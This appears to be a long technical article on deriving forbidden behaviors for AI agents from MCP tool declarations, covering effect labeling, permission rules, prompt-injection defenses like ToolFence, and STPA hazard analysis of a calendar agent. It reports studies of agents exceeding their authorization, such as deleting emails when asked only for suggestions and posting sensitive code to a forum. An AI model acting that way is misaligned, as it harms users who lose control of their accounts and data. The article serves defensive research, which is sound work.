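# Generating an AI Agent's Forbidden Behaviors from Its Declared Tools

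## What a tool declaration contains and what a list of prohibitions must do

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by acting on other software, for example by reading a calendar, editing a file or sending an email. The model reaches that software through tools. Each tool has a tool declaration, a short machine-readable text that gives the tool's name, purpose and accepted inputs. Together, an agent's declarations describe what it can do, and a program or a second language model can use them to write a list of what the agent must not do. How reliable that list is depends on what the declarations contain and what the list is for.

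### Agents and tool calls

A language model without tools produces only text. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) described how such a model suggests steps, such as opening the calendar or sending the email, and the user carries them out one by one. With tools, the agent takes those steps itself, in a loop. On each pass, the model plans and decides whether it needs a tool. If it does, it writes a tool call, which consists of the tool's name and a value for each input. Ordinary software runs the call and returns the result to the model, which then uses it to plan again.

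Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, use the example of an agent that resolves scheduling conflicts after each edit to the user's calendar. It has three tools: `list_events`, `update_event` and `send_email`. If a new appointment collides with a noon meeting, the agent might list the day's events, move the meeting to three o'clock and email the attendees. Doshi and colleagues chose a narrow agent because they think a general-purpose agent's scope is too wide for anyone to state its safety requirements precisely. Even this narrow agent could overwrite an important event or put a private detail into an email.

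### The fields of a declaration

Most of the declarations discussed below follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard agents use to discover tools, read their declarations and call them. Anthropic introduced it in November 2024. Before that, connecting M applications to N tools could take M × N custom integrations (Li, Wu and colleagues, *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, 2026). The US National Security Agency (NSA) called the protocol a de facto standard in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), and Model Context Protocol (2026) reported in July that developers were downloading its main software kits close to half a billion times a month. Some agent extensions bypass MCP. Agent Skills, a format Anthropic introduced in October 2025, bundles a natural-language instruction file with optional scripts and has no typed list of operations, so a generator that reads only tool declarations will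 miss most of what a skill adds.

In MCP, the client is the software on the agent's side and the server is the program that offers the tools. The client requests the tool declarations from the server and passes them to the model. When the model picks a tool, the client sends the call to the server and brings back the result. Every call therefore passes through the client before it runs, so the client is a natural place to check it.

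Doshi and colleagues give each calendar tool a name and one line of description. Written out in MCP's format, with plausible inputs and hints filled in, `update_event` looks like this:

```json
{
  "name": "update_event",
  "description": "Modifies the details of a given event.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "event_id":  { "type": "string" },
      "title":     { "type": "string" },
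      "start":     { "type": "string" },
      "end":       { "type": "string" },
      "attendees": { "type": "array", "items": { "type": "string" } }
    },
    "required": ["event_id"]
  },
  "annotations": {
    "readOnlyHint": false,
    "destructiveHint": true
  }
}
```

The `name` identifies the tool, and the model writes it in every call. The `description` is free text that helps the model judge when to use the tool. The `inputSchema` lists the inputs in JSON Schema, a standard notation for structured data. Here every call must include an event identifier and may include a new title, new times or a new list of attendees. The `annotations` field gives optional hints about the tool's behavior. A declaration can also include a display title, icons and a schema for the tool's output, according to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the tools page of the current specification, dated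 July 28, 2026.

A schema determines only whether a call is well formed, and a call that emails the wrong person can be well formed. MCP's four hints about behavior come closer to what a list of prohibitions needs. `readOnlyHint` marks a tool that does not modify its environment. For a tool that does, `destructiveHint` separates possibly destructive changes from purely additive ones. `idempotentHint` means that repeating a call with the same inputs has no further effect, and `openWorldHint` means that the tool may deal with outside entities, as a web search does. By default, a client should assume that a tool without hints can modify and destroy things, is unsafe to repeat, and reaches the outside world.

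With the same kind of filling-in, the calendar agent's three declarations come to this:

| Tool | Description | Inputs | `readOnlyHint` | `destructiveHint` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `list_events` | Lists all events with their details | none | true | not applicable |
| `update_event` | Modifies the details of a given event | `event_id`; optionally `title`, `start`, `end`, `attendees` | false | true |
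| `send_email` | Sends an email to an address | `address`, `title`, `content` | false | false |

The last cell is correctly `false` because sending an email adds a message and deletes nothing, even though nobody can take the email back. A client that asked for confirmation only before destructive calls would therefore let this agent send any email without confirmation.

The specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. This rule is a binding "must", whereas the specification only recommends, with a "should", that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. The notes in the protocol's schema, which Model Context Protocol's *v2026_07_28* reproduces for Python programmers, add that clients should never decide about tool use based on hints from an untrusted server. According to a March blog post by Model Context Protocol (2026), Justin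 Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked during the original review what use a client could make of a flag it could not trust. The compromise was to call every flag a hint and let each client decide how much weight to give it. In practice, according to the same post, most clients trust any server that has been installed.

A hint that a tool is destructive can be used to tighten a rule even if it comes from an untrusted server, because the worst result is a needless question to the user. A read-only hint justifies loosening a rule only if the server is trusted. Many servers supply no hints, and clients vary in how strictly they apply the pessimistic defaults. The description and input schema come from the same server and can also be wrong or incomplete.

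Declarations in commercial products are longer than these and mix facts with instructions. In Google's *MCP Tools Reference*, the description of `list_events` includes an instruction to the model to set no time limits unless the user asks for them. Google's `update_event` tool has an optional notification setting that defaults to ALL, so a call that changes an event can also send email, which a generator that relied on the tool's name would miss.

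### Prohibitions, policies and rules

A prohibition states one thing the agent must not do, either at all or under stated conditions. For the calendar agent, one prohibition is "The agent must not email anyone outside the company unless the user confirms." A generated specification is the whole set of prohibitions that a program or language model produces for one agent, and it may be in plain English. A policy is a specification in a form that software can check against each tool call. The email prohibition is easy to convert into this form because every `send_email` call contains an address that software can compare with the company's domain. "The agent must not reveal private details" is much harder to convert because someone or something has to judge the `content`.

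Many agent products express policies as allow, ask and deny rules. In Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, an allow rule lets a call run without approval, an ask rule prompts the user to confirm it, and a deny rule prevents it. Claude Code checks deny rules, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first one that matches the call. Docker's own agent software uses the same three lists but checks them in the order deny, allow, ask. If a company allows `send_email` in general and adds an ask rule for outside addresses, an email to an outsider waits for the user's confirmation under Claude Code's order. Under Docker's order, the general allow rule matches first and the email is sent without confirmation. A generator therefore has to know which product will run its rules, because the same rules can have different effects in each.

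Doshi and colleagues propose a fourth list, of things that must happen. Their calendar agent has to email every attendee once after each change. Prohibitions alone do not capture such duties, and an agent that never calls a tool breaks no prohibitions.

### What people use the list for

A generated specification can block calls while the agent runs, score the agent in tests, or inform the person who approves its deployment. These uses have different requirements, so a list that works for one may be of little help for another.

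Blocking is the most demanding. Doshi and colleagues want software independent of the agent to intercept and evaluate every tool call before it runs, so that the agent cannot get around the rules. Each prohibition must then be a test that the software can apply immediately, using the call and whatever the software has recorded so far. Mistakes take effect at once, whether the software allows an action it should have stopped (under-blocking) or stops or questions an acceptable one (over-blocking).

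A tester can work with looser wording, because the run is over and the whole record is available. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) write an "authorization contract" for each test task, containing the user's instruction, the criteria for completing the task and a list of actions the user has not authorized. A run counts as a violation if the agent performs any listed action. In one task, the user asks the agent to diagnose a compilation error and consult a forum, and the listed action is posting through the user's account. The agent posted a reply containing sensitive code and then reported the correct fix, so it completed the task but broke the contract. A language model judges the runs, with help from programs that compare files before and after. On a sample of 100 runs, the model agreed with a human annotator about violations 97% of the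 time. The test environment deliberately leaves the forbidden action possible so that the tester can see whether the agent takes it.

The person who approves a deployment needs a few plain sentences about what the agent can still do once every rule is in force and what the rules do not cover. They would learn little from a page of address patterns and argument checks. MCP's specification recommends that applications make clear which tools the model can use, but an approver given only a list of tools must still work out which uses are off limits.

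### Forbidding some actions or allowing only some

Much of the work on restricting agents is based on the principle of least privilege, which is that an agent should have only the authority its task needs. The NSA describes a case where users of the MCP server for GitHub, a site where programmers store code, did not follow this principle. They gave the server blanket access to act for them, when they could have limited it to particular repositories or operations. Malicious or compromised tools could then read private repositories and publish their contents in public ones.

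A list of prohibitions permits everything it doesn't name, so the agent may do anything the author forgot to forbid. The alternative is to list what is allowed and forbid the rest, which blocks anything the author forgot to allow. People are more likely to notice this over-blocking than the under-blocking caused by gaps in a list of prohibitions, because over-blocking stops legitimate work. If the calendar server later adds a `delete_event` tool, an existing list of prohibitions won't block it, but a list of allowed tools will.

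Allowing only some tools helps less with the calendar agent as it stands, because its task needs all three. The risks lie in the inputs, such as whose address and which details the agent uses, and in the order of the calls. A useful specification has to cover both the inputs and the order, however its author builds it.

### Why generate the list at all

A careful developer could write the prohibitions for three tools by hand in an afternoon. One reason to automate the work anyway is that users tend to describe a task without stating its limits. Zhang and colleagues do not measure how often this happens, but they point out that agents receive their authority largely through natural-language instructions, which are ambiguous and depend on context. In their example, a user asks an agent to suggest which messages in a work inbox could be archived or deleted. The agent returns its suggestions,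 but it has already archived several threads and deleted a handful of emails. Nothing important is lost, and the user never said "do not delete anything", but most people would still say that the agent had exceeded its instructions.

To measure how often agents do this, Zhang and colleagues at Northeastern, Carnegie Mellon and UNC Chapel Hill collected 44 documented cases and expanded them into 286 tasks. They ran each task with four models, at low and high reasoning effort, in three harnesses (the software that runs the model's loop and connects its tools). In 19.2% of the 6,864 runs, the agent did something on the task's list of unauthorized actions. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 configurations. It was almost the same at low reasoning effort (19.3%) as at high (19.1%), and runs that completed the task were about as likely to contain a violation (19.1%) as runs overall.

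Much of what the study recorded is overreach, meaning action outside what the user asked for or authorized, with no attacker involved. On 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents violated the contract in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressures and in 17.6% of runs with malicious instructions planted in their surroundings. Agents that consulted the user before finishing had a lower violation rate, 14.0% against 21.6%, but this is a correlation, and the simulated user always answered.

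Zhang and colleagues read too much into the headline figure when they say that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one of them to go beyond what the user authorized. The tasks descend from cases in which an agent had already overstepped, and each one puts some pressure on the agent to do so again, so the rate in everyday use could be much lower. On the other hand, the scoring counts only the listed actions, so it misses any other overstepping. The study is better evidence that current agents often misjudge their limits when they have to infer them in situations known to be tricky. Its lists also had the advantage of starting from incidents that had already happened, whereas a generator working from tool declarations has to name the bad action in advance, without knowing what the user will ask for.

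The other reason to automate is that tool sets change. MCP allows a server's list of tools to change over time and recommends that the server notify subscribed clients when it does. The list can also depend on the caller's permissions, so two users of one agent may have different tools. Users routinely combine tools from several servers in one session. The NSA warns that a server can often change its capabilities or data access after it has been approved, without new approval and frequently without users knowing. These changes can make a handwritten list of prohibitions out of date. A program can generate a new one whenever the declarations change, though someone still has to read it.

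## Classifying tools by their effects

Most generators begin by having a language model read each tool's declaration and assign effect labels, which are categories for what the tool can do, such as read, send, spend or delete. Prohibitions can then refer to labels instead of individual tools. A rule against deleting without confirmation covers every tool labeled "delete" on any server. It would also cover a `delete_event` tool added to the calendar server later, provided the model labeled it correctly.

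The coarsest useful scheme separates tools that change something outside the agent from tools that don't. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) sorted 177,436 public MCP tools into perception tools, which read data, reasoning tools, which analyze it, and action tools, which make external changes. Action tools' share of use, estimated from download counts, rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. A generator that forbade every action tool would therefore forbid most current tool use, so it needs finer labels.

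### Labels for the calendar agent

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, labels each tool on three dimensions. The first is action type, and a tool can have more than one: read or search, create, modify or manage, delete, send, spend, execute, control something physical, handle credentials or identity, or other. The second, data sensitivity, is whether the tool handles health, identity, financial, location or personal-communication data. The third, externality, is whether the action affects only the user's own environment or also other people, money or the physical world. Because action type and data sensitivity are separate, the labels can describe a tool that reads bank records, which exposes sensitive data without changing anything.

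Under this scheme, a careful reader might label the calendar agent's three tools as follows:

| Tool | Action type | Data sensitivity | Externality |
|---|---|---|---|
| `list_events` | read | location, perhaps personal communication | user's own environment |
| `update_event` | modify, perhaps also send | location, perhaps personal communication | other people, if the event has attendees |
| `send_email` | send | personal communication | other people |

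The "send" label covers sending email, which MCP's destructive hint does not. `update_event` is harder to label because some calendar services, like Google's, can email attendees after a change, so whether to add "send" depends on a guess about the service behind the tool. `list_events` fits the sensitivity categories poorly because a calendar entry can reveal a clinic visit or a job interview, and the declaration doesn't show what this user's calendar contains.

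*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) uses a different scheme, with three action labels (read, write and execute) and ratings for the sensitivity of the operation, the privacy of its output and whether that output could contain malicious text. Both a model and human annotators rated a tool that reads Google Calendar as highly sensitive and a tool that sends Gmail messages as moderately sensitive. The model's instructions give sending email as an example of moderate sensitivity, in the same class as reversible damage, although sending an email cannot be undone.

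The scheme also has no label for deletion. It labels a tool that deletes a GitHub repository "write" and one that deletes an email "execute", so no rule based on its action labels could forbid deletion without also forbidding other actions.

### How well a model assigns the labels

Yan tested this step in August 2026 with a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and an MCP server. When the server lists its tools, the proxy sends each tool's name, description and input schema to Claude Sonnet 5, an Anthropic model, and stores the labels the model returns. The proxy later checks each tool call against the user's rules and applies the strictest rule that matches.

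Yan collected 538 tools from 36 MCP servers and chose 120 for the evaluation, deliberately including ambiguous and high-stakes ones. Three people independently labeled all 120 from the declarations alone, without running the tools or reading their code. Their agreement was 0.88 for action type and 0.89 for the other two dimensions, on scales where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The test therefore measures whether a model reads a declaration as people do. A label that fits the description would count as correct even if the tool behaves differently.

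Yan used 20 of the tools to refine the model's instructions, then froze them and tested the model on the remaining 100. The model's full set of action labels matched the human set for 69.0% of the tools. Its main action label was right for 90.0%, its data-sensitivity label for 77.8% and its externality label for 86.9%.

The gap between 69.0% and 90.0% matters because a rule can depend on a secondary label. Suppose the correct labels for `update_event` are "modify" and "send", and the model returns only "modify". The main action is right, but a rule against sending will not stop the tool from emailing every attendee.

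Yan also compared the model with three simpler methods on all 120 tools, including the 20 used for refinement:

| Method | How it labels a tool | Full set correct | Main action correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Reads the name, description and input schema | 72.5% | 90.0% |
| Keyword matching | Looks for action words in the name or description | 43.3% | 78.3% |
| OAuth-style scopes | Assigns a broad read, write or admin permission, then expands it into action labels | 16.7% | 75.8% |
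| Nearest neighbor | Copies the labels of the tool with the most similar text | 43.3% | 45.8% |

Keyword matching comes fairly close on a tool's main action, since the tool's name often contains the right verb. It does much worse on the full set of effects, which includes secondary ones. The permission-based method, modeled on the access levels that apps request through the OAuth standard, does worst there because it groups very different actions under one level.

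Keywords can be enough when there are fewer labels. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) treats a tool as read-only if the first verb in its name and the first verb in its description are both on a list of reading verbs. If either is on a list of effect verbs, such as "send" or "pay", the tool counts as a write tool. The software blocks any tool it cannot classify. The results matched reference labels from a language model on all 74 tools in AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated office, chat, banking and travel tools, and Xu and colleagues also checked the classification by hand. This is compatible with Yan's result, because choosing between two labels is much easier than choosing among ten, and Yan picked difficult tools on purpose. A verb list also gives the same answer every time, and it would sort the three calendar tools correctly.

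Models seem better at recognizing what a tool does than at judging how sensitive it is. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, OpenAI's o1 and human annotators labeled 80 tools separately. On the same kind of scale, their agreement was 0.89 for the action and 0.77 for sensitivity, the lowest of the five attributes. People rated a tool that opens web pages as moderately sensitive because it could help a phishing attack, while the model labeled it a low-sensitivity read. Yan's mapper was also weaker on data sensitivity than on the main action, even though the human annotators agreed with each other just as well on sensitivity as on actions.

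### What wrong labels do to a rule

Yan simulated a "never" rule for each action category to find out how much labeling errors matter. The rules failed to stop 14% of the tools that belonged to the blocked category and stopped 4% of the tools that did not.

To guard against such errors, the proxy prompts the user for approval before running any tool for which the model's reported confidence in its classification is below 0.6. This reduced the share of tools that could bypass a "never" rule without review from 14% to 11%, but raised the rate of unnecessary prompts from 4% to 7%. It caught few of the misses because only 3 of the 120 tools fell below the threshold. A prompt is also weaker than a block because the user can approve the call, as participants in Yan's user study often did.

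A 14% miss rate adds up quickly over a set of tools. Suppose an agent has ten tools that a "never" rule should stop, and the mapper misses each one independently with probability 0.14. The chance that it catches all ten is 0.86^10, or about 22%, so the chance that at least one slips through is:

1 − 0.86^10 ≈ 78%

With the confidence safeguard, the chance that the mapper misses at least one of ten dangerous tools is 1 − 0.89^10, or about 69%. Without the safeguard, the chance is 26% even with only two dangerous tools. To bring the chance for ten tools below 5%, the mapper would have to miss no more than about one dangerous tool in 200.

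These figures probably overstate the risk of misses for ordinary tools, because the test set was deliberately hard. The misses are also unlikely to be independent. One model reads all ten declarations, and tools from the same server tend to share an author and a style, so the model may repeat a mistake. If misses cluster in this way, the chance of at least one is lower than 78%, but the chance of several is higher. The expected number is still 1.4 of the ten. However, Yan did not test names or descriptions written to mislead the classifier, which could raise the miss rate. Yan concludes that the mapper is not reliable enough to be a security boundary by itself.

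The labels can also change from one run to the next. Yan picked 10 difficult tools and 10 clear ones and classified each ten times. The clear tools got the same labels every time. Among the difficult ones, the action label varied for five, the data-sensitivity label for four and the externality label for five. The proxy normally keeps the first labels it gets, so a "never" rule could cover an ambiguous tool on one computer and miss the same tool on another. Regenerating a specification to keep it current could also change what it forbids, even if no tool has changed.

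A generator could instead classify each tool several times and keep every action label that appears. Because the strictest matching rule applies, this would turn some of the misses into extra restrictions. It would not correct mistakes that the model makes every time.

Human review can catch some of those and need not take long. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* recommends having people check and correct the model's labels. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) used a model to find MCP tools that can read private data or bring in outside content, and reviewers could check the model's output for most tools in about 10 seconds each. At that pace, a person could check 100 tools in under 20 minutes. Checking every label, rather than only those below a confidence threshold, also gives the reviewer a chance to notice wrong labels that have high confidence scores.

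### Labeling the inputs

Even a correct tool label is the same for every call to the tool. For example, `send_email` has the label "send" whether the agent writes to a colleague or a stranger. Some generators therefore also label each input by its role in the call.

*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) classifies tools by their effects as part of a defense against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads. Before the agent sees any outside content, a model reads the tools' descriptions and schemas and produces a manifest. For each tool, the manifest lists an operation and an effect label, such as read, communication, financial, external write or delete. It also flags every "authority-sensitive" input, such as a recipient, an amount or a destination, where a changed value can turn an authorized call into an unauthorized one. The prompt instructs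 the model to consider the descriptions and schemas as a whole and not to infer risk from fragments of names.

The paper's example is `send_money(recipient, amount)`, which has the effect label "financial" and two sensitive inputs. An ordinary allow rule for this tool would permit a payment to anyone. Because these inputs are flagged, ToolFence can require the recipient and amount to match the user's request exactly and permit the payment only once. For the calendar agent, the same approach would flag the address in `send_email` and the event identifier, times and attendees in `update_event`.

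ToolFence keeps the reviewed manifest separate from the tool catalog that the agent sees. A server that rewrites its descriptions can still mislead the agent, but it cannot loosen the labels that the enforcing software uses. In one test with the model Llama 3.3 70B, attacks succeeded 5.1% of the time against the full system and 24.0% of the time after Li and colleagues removed the checks on sensitive inputs. The agent completed about the same share of tasks under attack with the checks (44.3%) as without them (45.0%). The checks clearly helped block attacks, but the comparison does not measure how often the classifier flags the right inputs.

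Input roles are harder to get right than tool types, at least for fixed rules. The rules in *CapLite* classified all 74 tools correctly but agreed with the reference labels on only 57 of 79 inputs. In five of the 22 mismatches, the rules were too strict. In the other 17, the reference label counted the input as deciding whom or what the call affects, but the rules did not. Many of these inputs were the dates and times of events, reservations and transactions.

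CapLite does not require dates and times to come from the user's request, so planted text could move a meeting. Whether a time is protected can also depend on what the developer named the input, because the rules recognize times by words such as "time" or "date" in the name, or by a date format in the description. The example declaration for `update_event` calls its inputs `start` and `end` and does not describe them, so the rules would protect both. Renaming `start` to `start_time` would remove its protection.

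A flag shows which value to check, but whether that value is acceptable depends on what the user asked for. *MetaPermit* (Ma, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) has a model answer five fixed questions about every proposed call, including whether the user's request justifies its inputs. A fixed policy then allows or denies the call based on the answers. If the user asks the agent to repay Bob, the policy allows a payment to Bob but denies a payment to an attacker through the same tool. This requires another model judgment before each call, and a generator cannot work out the answers in advance from the declarations because they depend on the user's request.

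### Going straight from declaration to rule

Some generators don't use the labels. Archestra's *Policy Configuration* describes one that is part of a commercial platform for managing agents and their tools. The generator sends a model the tool's name, description, input schema and server name. The model returns two settings and a written explanation, which the platform stores for auditing.

The call policy determines when the tool may run. It can allow calls even after the agent has read untrusted data, allow them only while everything the agent has read is trusted, or always block them. The result policy determines how the platform treats the tool's output. The platform can trust the result, mark it as untrusted, block it, or pass it through a "dual LLM" arrangement, in which a separate model handles the untrusted text. The prompt includes examples to keep the decisions consistent. In one,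 a web search may run, but its results go through the separate model. In another, a tool that writes files is blocked, although its results are trusted.

The result policy covers a risk that a label such as "read" leaves out. `list_events` changes nothing, but if outsiders can send the user invitations, it may return text that an attacker wrote. The call policy suits the calendar agent less well. According to the documentation, "block always" is for tools that write data, execute code or send things externally. Taken literally, this would block both `update_event` and `send_email`, so the agent could see scheduling conflicts but do nothing about them. None of the three call settings is an "ask" rule, though an administrator can add approval requirements separately.

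Producing the rule in one step also makes mistakes harder to diagnose. If the generator blocks `update_event`, it may have misread the tool or been too strict about what to block, and a reviewer has only the stored explanation to help tell which. With labels, a reviewer can add "send" to a tool once, and every rule about sending will then apply to it.

An administrator can run the generator on selected tools or have it run automatically whenever someone assigns a new tool to an agent. The generator overwrites default policies but keeps custom ones that have conditions. In automatic mode, a misclassification takes effect before anyone reviews it. Archestra's *AI Tool Guardrails* presents the generated defaults as a quick starting point. The platform's documentation also describes a more cautious option, in which an agent drafts a first policy from the user's existing tools and explains what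 the policy allows and blocks. Archestra enforces the policy only after the user approves it.

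## Deriving prohibitions by hazard analysis

Even a correct effect label does not show which uses of a tool are wrong. Writing a prohibition also requires knowing what could go wrong and whom it would harm. Hazard analysis identifies both systematically by starting with possible losses and working back to the actions that could cause them.

Doshi and colleagues give an example in which nobody attacks the agent. A user adds an "STD treatment appointment" to the calendar for noon the next day, which conflicts with a work meeting with Bob. The agent offers to move the meeting to three o'clock, and the user agrees. The agent then emails colleagues about the change and discloses details of the appointment. Every tool worked as declared, and correct effect labels would not have revealed a problem. An ask rule on `update_event` would not have helped either, because the user approved moving the meeting.

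### How the method works

Doshi and colleagues adapt System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT. Safety engineers use it for aircraft and self-driving cars. *RL-STPA* (2026) explains that STPA treats accidents as failures to control a complex system adequately, whereas older methods look for chains of broken components. STPA suits agents because tools that are harmless separately can cause harm in combination.

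Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, describe four steps:

1. The analysts list the stakeholders and what each of them values. They turn each value into a loss, which is an event the stakeholder wants to avoid. They then look for hazards, which are conditions that could lead to a loss. Two aircraft flying too close together is a hazard, and the deaths in a collision are a loss.
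2. They map the control structure, which shows who or what controls each process, through which actions, and with what feedback.
3. They check each control action for ways it could cause a hazard. A controller might fail to take a necessary action, take a harmful one, act at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop too soon or continue too long.
4. They ask why each of these unsafe control actions might happen, then add or change safeguards and repeat the analysis.

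Prohibitions come from constraints, which hazard analysis can produce in two ways. The simpler way is to invert a hazard, so that "aircraft fly too close together" becomes "aircraft must keep a minimum distance." *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) derives constraints for advanced AI systems this way. One of them requires safeguards to match or exceed the model's actual capabilities at all times, which is a reasonable goal, but software could not check a tool call against it. The other way is to start from unsafe control actions, which gives more specific constraints because each one concerns a particular action in a particular situation.

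### The calendar agent's hazards

Doshi and colleagues use a shortened version of the method. Their direct stakeholder is the user, who values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. The other people attending an event are indirect stakeholders who value timely communication, so another loss is a delay in hearing about changes. The analysts then ask which system behaviors could lead to each loss, such as putting private information in an email. Finally, they decide which losses are important enough to address.

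In STPA's terms, the agent is a controller and its tool calls are control actions. Doshi and colleagues do not publish a full checklist of unsafe calls, but the four questions from step 3 are easy to apply to the two tools that change something:

| Problem | `update_event` | `send_email` |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The conflict remains and the user misses an appointment | An attendee never hears that the meeting moved |
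| Wrongly given | The agent moves a meeting that should have had priority | The email reveals a private appointment |
| Mistimed or out of order | The agent moves the meeting after people have set out for it | The agent announces a change, and the update then fails |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The agent moves one of two clashing meetings | The agent emails only some attendees, or keeps sending reminders |

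The last row only loosely fits tool calls, because a single call ends almost immediately. Its entries therefore treat a series of calls as one action.

Doshi and colleagues derive two requirements from their analysis. The first, a prohibition, limits notification emails to an event's essential details (its time, location, title and description) and excludes private information, such as a personal reason for the change, unless the user explicitly authorizes it. The second, a duty, requires the agent to promptly notify all other attendees whenever it updates an event.

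### From requirements to specifications

The first requirement depends on a judgment about what is private. Doshi and colleagues replace that judgment with a rule about where data may go. All details of an event are private from people who are not attending it, and no `send_email` call may include anything private from its recipient. Bob is not attending the medical appointment, so nothing about it may reach him. The software no longer has to recognize that an appointment title is sensitive, and a keyword filter or a second language model could fail to recognize that.

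The rule also covers derived information, which must be at least as private as its source. Otherwise, the agent could avoid the restriction by paraphrasing. Taken literally, the rule could make even the new meeting time private, because the agent chose it to make room for the appointment. The specification lets users confirm privacy labels, but asking them about every routine email would remove much of the benefit of having an agent.

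The second requirement becomes a rule that one `send_email` call to every attendee must directly follow each `update_event` call. This is more precise than "promptly", but it covers all attendees, who could include the user, whereas the requirement concerns only the *other* attendees. If the calendar service already emails attendees after an update, as Google's tool does by default, the specification would make the agent send everyone a second message.

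Doshi and colleagues then sort the permitted, required and forbidden behavior into four tiers:

| Tier | What the software does | Calendar example |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Denies an unacceptable flow | Private data may not go into `send_email` |
| Mustlist | Requires a flow | The agent must email each attendee once after an update |
| Allowlist | Permits a safe flow without asking | The first email to each attendee after an update needs no confirmation that it is necessary |
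| Confirmation | Asks the user | The user must confirm before private information goes into an email |

Developers can choose how strictly to apply the tiers. The most cautious option that Doshi and colleagues mention is to block `send_email` whenever the agent has called `list_events`. This would prevent the leak but also stop the notifications that the second specification requires, because the agent has to list events to find a conflict. A less restrictive option is to hide unrelated events from the model before it writes the email. Developers who accept more risk could allow emails that use approved templates, or ask for confirmation only when the recipient is outside the company.

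Most of these options depend on labels that MCP declarations do not currently provide. Doshi and colleagues propose requiring servers to label, at a minimum, what each tool can do, whether its data is confidential, and whether its output is trustworthy. The software could then keep data labeled "private" from reaching any tool that writes to the outside world. If a label for personal information is "unsure", the software could ask the user. A company can probably trust such labels on its own tools. For other tools, Doshi and colleagues suggest using only trusted vendors or requiring certification.

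### What the Alloy check established

To test the idea, Doshi and colleagues modeled the system in Alloy, a language for describing a design in formal logic. The model contains the agent's steps, its tools and the messages between them, with labels for confidentiality and integrity. In this model, a leak occurs if private data reaches an unauthorized tool. Alloy's analyzer then searches every sequence of steps up to a fixed size for a leak.

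Without any policy, the analyzer quickly found sequences that put private data in an external email, but it found none once the policy and its confirmation steps were in place. The agent could still carry out useful sequences, such as creating an event, rescheduling it and emailing the participants without leaking anything.

The check is good evidence that the rules are consistent and block the leak as the model defines it, within the size limit, but it does not cover longer sequences. It also assumes correct labels. Labeling is one of the hardest parts in practice because a real agent feeds tool results into a language model, whose next output may depend on any of them. This makes it difficult to tell which private facts have influenced an email. Alloy also could not reveal a hazard that the analysts had left out of the model. Doshi and colleagues had not yet built software to enforce the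 rules on a working agent.

### What the declarations did not supply

The three declarations show that the agent can read event details and send text to an address, so a generator could infer that a leak is possible. Almost everything else in the analysis came from outside the declarations. Doshi and colleagues supplied the agent's purpose, the stakeholders, what those stakeholders value, and the choice of which losses to prevent.

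A language model can fill some of these gaps from general knowledge. It will probably infer that people want to keep medical appointments private and that attendees want to know when a meeting moves, but it cannot infer that a particular company never moves board meetings without an assistant's approval. The attendees' identities are unknown until the agent reads the calendar, so the generated rule has to refer to "attendees of this event" and leave the enforcing software to look them up.

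### How well language models perform the analysis

Models are good at producing long lists of possible problems. Hong and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to analyze a simple chatbot that recommends hiking trails. They identified 20 stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards in a few minutes for less than $2. With human supervision, the model merged the hazards into 50. Some were useful and easy to overlook, such as recommending trails in ecologically sensitive areas. Others were minor or far-fetched, and the team designed safeguards for only three of the 50. They conclude that developers still have to judge severity and decide what to focus on. Their example suggests that a generator could easily produce more candidate prohibitions than anyone would want to review, though it does not measure accuracy.

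In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) measured GPT-4o's accuracy by giving it the losses, hazards and a control diagram for an aircraft's wheel brakes and asking for 50 unsafe control actions. People familiar with STPA judged 39 correct and useful, six correct but useless, and five incorrect. The model also wrote 50 loss scenarios, which explain how a hazard might arise, and the reviewers judged 49 correct and useful. Two earlier studies with older models found that half or fewer of the outputs were correct.

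The 98% score for loss scenarios is too generous. The prompt included hazards from unrelated systems, and 22 of the 50 scenarios concerned those hazards. The reviewers accepted all 22, including a satellite communication error that prevents the collection of scientific data, which has nothing to do with wheel brakes. The wheel-brake example also comes from a public handbook that GPT-4o may have seen in training. Most importantly for a list of prohibitions, the study measured how many of the model's suggestions were good but not how many dangers it missed.

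*Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (Chen and Fleming, 2026) measured omissions in an earlier step, in which four models identified the components of control systems, such as sensors and actuators, in 100 patents. With a single query, the models found 65.6% of the components on average. Combining the answers to four queries raised this to 92.1%, but the share of answers that were correct fell from 57% to 17%, partly because the models gave the same component several names. After further queries to check and merge the candidates, the models found 81% of the components, and 74% of their answers were correct.

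An analysis that misses a component also misses every unsafe action involving it. This problem is smaller for an agent with declared tools, because the client has an exact list of the calls the agent can make. A generator can go through that list mechanically and apply the four STPA questions to each tool, which gives 12 questions for the calendar agent.

When Chen and Fleming asked the models to describe all the safety concerns at once, they got about four cases per system. When a program combined every component with every type of failure and had the model describe each combination, they got about 111. Both figures include cases whether or not they are correct, and some of the 111 do not matter. Still, the difference is strong evidence against asking a model for a complete list of prohibitions in a single prompt.

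Most of these results come from GPT-4o and other models of its time. Current models are much more capable and would probably make fewer errors, but they would still need information about this agent's users and their priorities.

### Applying STPA to the generator

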